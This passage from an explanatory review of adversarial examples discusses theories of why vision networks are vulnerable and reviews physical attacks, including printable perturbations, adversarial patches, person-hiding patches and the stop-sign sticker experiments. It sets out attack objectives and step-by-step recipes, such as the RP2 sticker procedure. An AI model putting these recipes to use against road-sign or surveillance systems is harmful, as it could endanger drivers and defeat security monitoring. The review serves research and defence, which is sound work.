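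Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that behave like that. He changed PGD so that each perturbation had to fool one network while ten others kept giving the correct label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations reached the target label on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But they transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the resulting network had 2.5% accuracy on normal images, against 23.7% with PGD.

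Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data.

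Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing faults in models will therefore not be enough. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace's objection, because training on Nakkiran's labels doesn't reproduce the first network's ability, even though those labels match the first network's outputs just as well.

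On this evidence, both kinds of adversarial example exist, and standard attacks mostly find the kind that uses real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Bugs are of little use to an attacker who has to rely on examples transferring from one model to another.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

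The most recent of the four explanations concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Features don't interfere with one another if their directions are at right angles, but a layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 such directions. ResNet-18, a common ImageNet network, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Networks represent more features than a layer has numbers by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

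The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose the "dog" direction overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the dog reading, the same as raising the dog feature itself by 1. The arithmetic is similar to that in the linear explanation, except that the small changes are made to features inside the network instead of pixels.

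*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, but drew no firm conclusion about real models. Gorton and Lewis showed that making small networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced their superposition.

Gorton and Lewis studied superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly, because nobody can measure it directly in a full-sized network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the activations into individual features. It reconstructed the activations of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately, which suggests that the features in those versions overlap less. In an ordinary ResNet-18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of these features at the last stage as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but robust training could have simplified the activations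 without reducing superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) removed superposition in a small artificial task by giving the network one dimension for every class. They then made 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example, and all failed. They also tested vision transformers with a narrow layer added just before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes closely predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the eight classes not involved in the attack (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

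Researchers are still proposing other causes. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the weakness to the final layer, which scores classes with weighted sums. Replacing that layer with one that measures the distance to a typical example of each class made an ordinarily trained network much more robust to very small perturbations, but worse at telling similar classes apart.

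### Do the perturbations affect people?

If perturbations contain real features of the target class, people might respond to them slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, some of which had an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to see. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

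In one test, people chose between two labels for each image, and neither was correct. The image was altered to look more like one of the two to a classifier. For example, a picture of an airplane might be perturbed towards "dog". People chose the target label more often than the 50% expected by chance in all three groups of images: pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes.

In another test, the right answer was one of the options. The researchers compared each perturbation with the same one turned upside down, which should degrade the picture equally. With pictures of pets, 22 of 35 people did worse when the perturbation was the right way up. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

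These perturbations affect people much less than they affect models. They succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that weren't used to make them, but when the perturbations were turned upside down, they changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers. People with unlimited time generally still saw the correct class. An ordinary network can't re-examine the image, and it fails at a quarter of this perturbation budget or less.

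In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also report that adversarial perturbations influence people, though they note that a person might dismiss such a perturbation as a harmless imaging artifact.

Other researchers have asked whether people can guess the label a machine will give an image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they reliably can, for images ranging from television static to photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and variable, and close to chance after controlling for the choice of images and possible answers. Even the first paper's result doesn't show that people share the weakness, because a person can guess a machine's answer without being fooled by the image.

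Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why people with time to look resist these images. Feedback connections in the brain, which the networks they tested lack, may make human vision more robust. Or people may have adversarial examples of their own that attacks computed on such networks can't produce.

### What would remove the weakness

The explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process, so several can be true together. The data may contain fragile patterns, the network may store them in overlapping directions, and its near-linear layers may let an attacker shift thousands of them at once. But the strongest versions of these explanations conflict and lead to different predictions about what would fix the problem.

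If linearity were the main cause, more nonlinear models should resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several, but every model nonlinear enough to resist attack did badly even on its training data. If geometry were the main cause, no training method could help much, but adversarial training has already helped a good deal. Adversarial bugs should become rarer with better training, and stopping training early was enough to achieve this for Nakkiran's black and white squares.

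Better ordinary training would make a network rely more on useful but fragile features, because they improve accuracy. The defender instead has to stop the network from relying on them, and may lose the accuracy they provided.

Gorton and Lewis also expect an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy if superposition is the primary cause, because superposition lets a network work as though it were much larger. But that trade-off comes from limited capacity, so a large enough network might be both robust and accurate. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a larger network would still find the same fragile patterns in the data and gain from using them. It would help to decide between the two explanations if researchers could remove superposition from a full-sized network, train it in the ordinary way and then attack it, but Gorton and Lewis say that no method for removing superposition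 from such a network exists yet.

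## How a perturbation is made to work in print

A printed pattern changes before it reaches the model. The printer and the light in the room both shift its colours. The camera adds blur and noise, and records the pattern from a distance and angle the attacker didn't choose, often against a background the attacker has never seen.

### What printing and photographing destroy

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how well ordinary digital attacks survive printing. For each attack, they perturbed 102 ImageNet photographs against Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive. Their main measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successfully attacked images that the classifier got right again once they were printed and photographed. An attack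 counted as successful if the classifier got the image right before it and wrong after it. The table gives results for a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on the digital images | Accuracy on photos of the printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

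Accuracy on photos of unaltered printouts was 71% to 80%. The attack that did best digitally lost most of its effect on paper, while the single-step FGSM attack lost very little. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler adjustments, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and ordinary iterated examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, including as many as 80% to 90% of the iterated ones.

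Kurakin and colleagues tested under easy conditions. They had the model's weights, used one printer and one phone, and photographed each page roughly straight on in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the photograph and crop it to the original framing, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested whether printed perturbations still work when the camera is farther away. The team printed 100 pictures of stop signs on A4 paper, with and without perturbations, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres for a full-sized sign. For iterated FGSM, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that no longer fool the classifier once photographed) rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. At 1.5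 metres, the detector YOLO found 27% of the perturbed signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching such a sign would misclassify it only from a small range of distances.

The best distance depends on the pattern, though. In a smaller test with 30 signs, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations against a separate sign classifier, which gave coarser patterns. The FGSM version worked better from farther away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of those signs, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones.

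Fine detail disappears with distance because a camera averages everything that falls within one of its pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate this effect for a decal on a vehicle's roof, seen from a drone. The decal is 2 metres, or 256 coloured cells, wide. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, it averages 256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.2 cells in each direction, and finer detail blurs into one colour. In their simulations, the decal's success rate against a model that labels every pixel fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

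Colour errors alone can be much larger than a small perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed whole-face perturbations that fooled a face recognition network every time in digital form, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as large.

### Optimizing for many views at once

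Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, published a method the same month, which they named expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack raises the target label's probability for one image. EOT raises the average log-probability over a range of viewing conditions:

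maximize over x′: average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or dimmer lighting, and t(x′) is what the camera would record under it. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label y*. The distance d measures how different the altered and original versions look under the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

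The optimization runs as follows:

1. Choose the range of conditions the pattern has to withstand.
2. Draw a batch of random transformations from that range and apply each one to the current pattern.
3. Run the classifier on every result and average the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of that average, back through the network and the transformations to the pattern, and adjust the pattern slightly.
5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

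Suppose a picture of a dog loses its label once the dog score drops by 0.5. One pattern lowers the score by 1.2 from the front but by only 0.1 from the left and from the right, an average of 0.47. Another lowers it by 0.6 from all three directions, enough to change the label each time. An attack computed only for the front view would produce the first pattern, while EOT would produce the second because its average drop is larger.

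For a solid object, the attacker optimizes the colours on its surface, and the transformation is a computer rendering of the object in a random pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that Inception-v3 would label "rifle" and a baseball it would label "espresso". They allowed any rotation and varied the brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2. They also multiplied each colour channel by a random factor of 0.7 to 1.3, because the printer's colours were inaccurate. They then photographed each object 100 times while walking around it.

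| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

This was strong evidence that a change of viewpoint does not protect a classifier, but it came from two objects and one undefended model whose weights the attackers had. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the turtle was not designed to work from far away. EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a more visible perturbation. EOT also needs a way to simulate the conditions, although the stop-sign stickers were optimized over real photographs instead.

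### Colours a printer can produce

Sharif and colleagues had already dealt with part of the problem when they designed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. To find out which colours their equipment could reproduce, they printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 representative colours. They then gave each pixel p of the pattern a non-printability score:

NPS(p) = |p − c₁| × |p − c₂| × … × |p − c₃₀|

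The score is zero if p matches any of the printable colours c, and it grows as p moves away from all of them. With only two printable greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.8 scores 0 and a pixel of 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The optimizer adds up the scores of all the pixels and minimizes the total along with the attack loss:

minimize over δ: sum over photos x of loss(x + δ) + 0.15 · TV(δ) + 0.25 · NPS(δ)

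Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalizing it makes the pattern smoother, which helps because cameras rarely capture sharp jumps between adjacent pixels accurately. Summing over many photographs of the wearer makes the pattern work for more than one pose, and Sharif and colleagues also shifted and rotated the eyeglass frames slightly at each step. They corrected the colours by sending the printer whichever value printed closest to the colour they wanted.

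Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. The attack had to fool two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. The table gives the share of photographs in which the network failed to recognize the wearer, and the share in which it identified the wearer as a randomly chosen target.

| Wearer | Not recognized (10 people) | Named as target (10 people) | Not recognized (143 people) | Named as target (143 people) |
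|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 87.87% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 100% | 16.22% |
| C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 100% | 100% |

The first network recognized wearer C every time when his frames covered about 6% of the image, so he needed larger ones covering 10%. Sharif and colleagues think this is because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in that network's training photographs. When they required a minimum confidence before accepting a match, wearer A's success rate fell from 87.87% to 48.48%, and the two rates near 16% fell to zero.

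The camera, its distance and the indoor lighting stayed the same, the wearers kept a neutral expression, and the researchers had the weights of both networks. (Their test on Face++, a commercial service, used only digitally edited images.) The comparison photographs showed the wearers without the frames, so any bold glasses might have caused some of the failures to recognize them. Sharif and colleagues mention that randomly coloured glasses immediately fooled Face++ on several images. The targeted results are better evidence for the method, because random frames would rarely cause a network to identify the wearer as one chosen person.

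Later attacks still use both penalties, including one in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025). Shrestha and colleagues instead measured 216 colours from their own printer and restricted the optimizer to colours the printer could reproduce. The measured colours were about 46% less vivid than those requested. This restriction raised the success rate on three of the six models in one group and lowered it on some others. Tests with eleven further patches showed that neither the duller colours nor the number of colours explained the difference.

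### The adversarial patch

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did not try to hide the perturbation. Their patch completely replaces a small region of the image and can contain any colours.

An attacker could change only a 7-by-7-pixel square of the dog-and-cat classifier's input, which covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image and contains 147 colour values. If each value starts in the middle of its range, the attacker can move it by 0.5 in whichever direction lowers the score. With weights of 0.01, the dog's score falls by 147 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.74, from 0.5 to −0.24. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 lowers the score by 0.96, which isn't much more. Changes of half the range are also far larger than the printing error that Sharif and colleagues measured.

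Brown and colleagues adapted EOT to make one patch work in any scene:

maximize over p: average over x, l and t of log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))

The function A applies the transformation t to the patch p and pastes the result into image x at location l. Because the average is taken over random images as well as random positions, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture. Brown and colleagues argue that such a patch works because a classifier has to give one label to an image that may contain several objects. In their account, the classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

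"Adversarial Patch" optimized a "toaster" patch against five ImageNet networks together and pasted it into test images at random positions, using 400 images for each patch size. The patch made the networks classify images as toasters more often than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size did. A patch optimized on four of the networks also worked on the fifth, although attacks of this kind need a much larger area than an attack on one known image.

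There is less evidence for printed patches. VGG-16, one of the five networks used to make the patch, classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also released a video, but they give no success rate over a set of photographs, distances or lighting conditions. On a phone app whose model they didn't have, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they didn't use a printability penalty.

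A patch succeeds less often when it has to work everywhere. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated aerial images. Patches optimized separately for each image succeeded on all 24, while a single patch optimized for many vehicles and views succeeded on 58.3%. A version limited to printable colours and a plausible design succeeded on 41.7%.

### Hiding a person from a detector

An attacker who wants to hide something from a detector has to suppress every detection of it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, did this for people, who vary much more in appearance than stop signs do. Their target was YOLOv2, which gives each candidate box an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class. They minimized

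α · NPS + β · TV + the highest objectness score

where α and β set the strength of the two printing penalties. At each step, they ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto the centre of each person it found. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise.

The patches were tested by pasting them into other photographs from the same collection. Recall, the share of people the detector found, was 100% without a patch, because the detector's own results served as the correct answers. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87.14%, and the optimized patch reduced it to 26.46%. A patch that lowered only the "person" score reduced recall only to 77.58%, because it tended to make the detector report a different object instead of nothing. One of the patches that lowered both scores came to resemble a teddy bear.

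Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. They report that it generally worked well but give no success rate. The person had to hold it in the right position, since the optimizer had only placed it at the centre of the body. The researchers developed the patch with full access to YOLOv2, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

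Printing the pattern on clothes removes the need to hold it in place. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimizes a pattern for a whole outfit on a simulated person, shown from all sides and at four sizes. In digital tests, the pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN 93.02% of the time. The rate was 58.96% when the pattern was optimized without varying the size.

### How well simulation predicts print

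Expectation over transformation (EOT) can only prepare a pattern for conditions that the simulation reproduces. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a patch designed to stop YOLOv3 from detecting nearby objects without covering them. They compared a printed copy with one digitally pasted into photographs of the same indoor scene. Size and rotation had similar effects on both, although the digital patch was stronger.

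Light was much harder to simulate. The printed patch stopped working when the image was overexposed, while the digital one worked at every brightness tested. Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3's detection score was 0.40 with the printed patch. It was 0.14 in a digital copy of the scene, whose colours a small neural network had matched as closely as it could, so the simulation made the patch look much more effective than it was. The experiment used one scene and plain paper, and the researchers repeated only the brightness and colour tests with a second camera.

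Small physical tests can also make a simulation look less accurate than it is. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above at matching scale. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights fooled the detector. But if the true success rate were 12.1%, the figure from their simulation, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time (0.879²¹ ≈ 0.07). They estimate that it would take around 100 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, to distinguish that rate from zero.

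## The 2018 stop-sign sticker experiment

The best-known physical adversarial example is a stop sign with a few black and white rectangles stuck to it, which a neural network labelled as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues posted the experiment online in July 2017 as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* and later retitled the paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They published it in 2018 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. That version lists Eykholt first, so the experiment is known by either author's name.

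The only car in the experiment carried a smartphone that filmed the sign, and the researchers then ran the video frames through classifiers they had trained themselves. Many accounts nevertheless suggest that the researchers fooled a real car's computer. Autoblog (2017) reported that they had worked out "how to hack self-driving cars", and some later retellings say the car was a Tesla. The sign went on show at the Science Museum in London (UW Security and Privacy Lab, *In London?*, 2019). The museum's catalogue entry, *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, describes stickers designed to confuse "the computer within an autonomous vehicle". The researchers themselves acknowledged that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable, in an FAQ summarized by UCSD CSE, the computer science department at the University of California San Diego.

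### How RP2 finds the pattern

The researchers' algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), computes a pattern for one particular sign. Like expectation over transformation, it averages the attack's loss over many viewing conditions. But it takes the distances and angles from real photographs of the sign, and simulates only some other effects, such as lighting. It solves

minimize over δ: λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(M · δ) + average over photos xᵢ of loss(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

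M is a mask of ones and zeros. Multiplying δ by M removes the perturbation wherever the mask is zero, so the attack leaves the background and most of the sign alone. The norm ‖M · δ‖ keeps the change small, and a larger λ makes it fainter. NPS is the non-printability score from the eyeglass-frame attack. The loss is low when the classifier outputs y*, the label the attacker wants. Tᵢ adjusts the pattern to match each photograph, for example by tilting it when the sign is tilted. Evtimov and colleagues used 34 photographs, none from the classifier's training or test data.

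A mask that covers the whole sign produces a poster, which the attacker prints at full size and lays over the real sign. It looks like a faded stop sign. Stickers need a smaller mask. The researchers tried one in the shape of the words LOVE and HATE, to resemble ordinary graffiti, but it worked only two-thirds of the time. They suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign with little influence on the label, so they added a search for the parts with more:

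1. Run RP2 with a mask over the whole sign, measuring the perturbation with the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
2. See where the perturbation concentrates, and draw rectangles over those regions as the new mask.
3. Run RP2 again inside the rectangles, with the ℓ2 norm.
4. Print the sign at full size, cut out the rectangles and stick them on a real stop sign, using the rest of the print as a stencil.

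The ℓ1 norm helps in step 1 because it doesn't penalize concentrated changes more than scattered ones. A change of 0.1 to each of 100 pixel values and a change of 1 to each of 10 values both have an ℓ1 size of 10, so the optimizer can put the whole change where it has the most effect. Their ℓ2 sizes are 1 and 3.2, so an ℓ2 penalty would push the optimizer to spread the change out.

For one of the two classifiers, this procedure produced solid black and solid white rectangles, which the researchers compare to abstract art. They then improved the stickers by hand. White areas printed on ordinary paper didn't look fully white in photographs, so they switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. Shrinking the photographs also blended the stickers' edges into the surrounding colours, so they made the stickers larger than the computed pattern. The reported success rates depend partly on these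 adjustments.

### The two classifiers

Evtimov and colleagues found no public classifier for US road signs, so they trained their own, LISA-CNN, which has three convolutional layers. Its data came from LISA, a collection of photographs of US signs. They kept the 17 most common of LISA's 47 sign types and used at most 500 training images of each, or 4,083 in all. LISA-CNN classified 91% of its test images correctly.

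GTSRB-CNN uses a published design known to work well on road signs. The researchers trained it on a German collection of road-sign images, but replaced the German stop signs with US ones because they had no German stop sign for the physical tests. The classifier scored 95.7% on its test set and 99.4% on 181 stop-sign photographs the researchers had taken themselves.

Both classifiers take a 32-by-32-pixel image of a single sign. If a 30-inch stop sign fills the image, each pixel covers about an inch of it. Neither classifier can find a sign in a street scene, so a person or another program has to crop the image first.

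### The lab and drive-by tests

The lab test used 15 camera positions: five angles from 0° to 60° at 5 feet, three angles at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and a straight-on view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. The researchers photographed both the altered sign and a clean one from each position. A position counted only if the classifier got the clean sign right, which LISA-CNN always did.

For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming from about 250 feet away until they passed it. They did this in a mostly empty parking lot while a team member held the sign. They recorded two videos for each version of the sign, cropped every tenth frame to the sign and ran the classifier on it.

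The table gives the share of images that received the target label.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Target label | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, faded poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% (15 of 15) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% (10 of 15) | – |
| Stop sign, art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% (15 of 15) | 84.8% (28 of 33) |
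| Stop sign, art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% (12 of 15) | 87.5% (28 of 32) |
| Right-turn sign, faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% (11 of 15) | – |

These percentages come from very few images. If each photograph were an independent trial, an attack that worked 82% of the time would score 15 out of 15 about once in twenty tests. The gap between 100% and 80% for the art stickers in the lab may therefore be due to chance. The drive-by frames provide less evidence than the same number of separate tests, because each set comes from only two videos and neighbouring frames look alike.

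Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. LISA-CNN labelled the clean stop sign correctly with an average confidence of 96.8%, while its average confidence in "speed limit 45" was 80.5% for the poster and 62.4% for the art stickers. From 5 feet away at 45°, it gave the art-sticker sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. GTSRB-CNN misclassified signs with higher confidence, assigning over 90% to the wrong speed limit at eight of the 15 positions.

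The attacks on LISA-CNN tended to fail close to the sign. The graffiti stickers succeeded at all seven positions 15 feet or more from the sign, and four of their five failures were at 5 feet. In the drive-by videos, both classifiers recognized the stop sign when the car was within about 5 feet of it, which is too late to brake. RP2 had not optimized the stickers for such short distances.

The right-turn sign fooled LISA-CNN more often than the 73.33% success rate indicates, because that rate counts only the images labelled "stop". The classifier labelled the other four "added lane" or "yield", so it never identified the sign correctly. But its confidence in "stop" was sometimes as low as 13%, and it had been trained on only 70 images of right-turn signs, the fewest of any class.

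The method also worked on Inception-v3, a much larger network. The network classified a microwave with a sticker on it as a "phone" at 9 of 10 positions. It classified a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a "cash machine" at 10 of 14 positions and never classified the mug correctly.

### White-box access and hand cropping

Evtimov and colleagues had the weights of every network they attacked, and they left open whether RP2 would work without access to the weights. They compared their stickered signs with clean signs rather than with signs carrying arbitrary stickers of the same size, so some errors may have come from covering part of the sign. As with the eyeglass frames, this is less of a concern for the targeted results.

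The cropping is a bigger concern because the researchers cropped every image by hand to match the photographs they had given RP2. They later retested the art stickers with a partly random crop that kept most or all of the sign in view. The share of images given the target label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, so careful cropping had helped the attacker get that label. It mattered less for causing errors in general, since LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the images and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them.

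### The objection from Lu and colleagues

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues had tested a detector, YOLO, in a paper posted about two weeks before RP2 appeared. They photographed small prints, and also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign, fixed a webcam to the windshield of a Lincoln MKZ and drove towards the sign several times. YOLO ran in the car on two frames per second. It labelled one perturbed sign a "sports ball" in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and Lu and colleagues thought the perturbation probably didn't cause those two errors. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames, so a few errors wouldn't matter.

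The printed signs carried older digital attacks, which did not account for changes in distance or angle. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient, because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs. RP2 accounted for both distance and angle, and Evtimov and colleagues presented it as evidence against the earlier paper's conclusion. Majority voting would not have helped their classifiers, because the art stickers fooled them in more than 80% of the drive-by frames.

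But Evtimov and colleagues had attacked classifiers, not detectors. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues give no frame counts for the videos because they considered the effect too strong to need a statistical test.

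They attributed the difference to the cropping. A sign photographed from 5 feet is eight times as wide in the picture as one photographed from 40 feet, but after cropping and resizing, both are 32 pixels wide. A sign seen at 60° looks half as wide as it does from the front, but stretching the crop into a square restores most of its shape. The images from the 15 lab positions would therefore differ much less after cropping and resizing than before. However, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that the stickers still came out narrower at steep angles, which was one reason they enlarged them.

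A detector draws its own box around each object, and the box is rarely exact, so an adversarial pattern has to work even when shifted or scaled within the box. A detector can also use the scene around the sign, and it usually has more pixels. Lu and colleagues calculate that each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers received.

These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but the October test is weak evidence of how much harder. The RP2 team had computed the stickers against two small classifiers, so running YOLO on the videos tested only whether the attack transferred to a very different model. A fair test would have needed stickers computed against YOLO. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

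That changed within two months. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had themselves fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, though they needed large perturbations. The same month, the RP2 team announced its own attack, which used new stickers, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team's blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), reported that the detectors found the stickered stop sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away.

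### The follow-up attack on YOLO

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) gave the method and the full counts in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The target was YOLOv2, which divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. The sign stays hidden only if YOLOv2 detects it in none of these boxes, so the researchers replaced RP2's loss with the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box. The optimizer lowers that probability until it falls below YOLO's detection threshold, which is 25% by default. Thys and colleagues later used a similar loss to hide people.

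Eykholt and colleagues also placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimization, because their early patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. They replaced the norm in RP2's objective with total variation, since the norm had produced blocky patterns that worked badly from farther away.

The researchers tested a full-sized poster and a pair of rectangular stickers placed at the top and bottom of a real stop sign. They filmed each sign starting from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

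| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 85.6% (202 of 236) | 85.0% (210 of 247) |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 72.5% (156 of 215) | 63.5% (146 of 230) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% (189 of 220) | 58.9% (146 of 248) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% (84 of 209) | 18.9% (47 of 249) |

YOLOv2 missed the sign in most frames under all four conditions, so a majority vote over the whole video would have missed it too. With the same vote, Faster R-CNN would have detected the sign outdoors. The stickers were especially ineffective when part of the sign was out of the frame, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

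The table probably overstates the effect of the patterns, because detectors also miss clean signs. Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed a clean sign filmed in the same way, and Lu and colleagues had found that YOLO missed many clean printed signs at a distance. The confidence threshold for Faster R-CNN was also 80%, so the attack counted as successful even if the model detected the sign with 75% confidence.

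The videos also cover only the last part of a car's approach. At 20 mph, a car travels 30 feet in about one second, so a car that had detected the sign from 100 feet would already have had time to start braking. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to future work, along with whether the attack would still work after the other processing in a real car. They found that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could hide the details of the pattern and make the attack fail.

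Eykholt and colleagues had some success with the opposite attack, which makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

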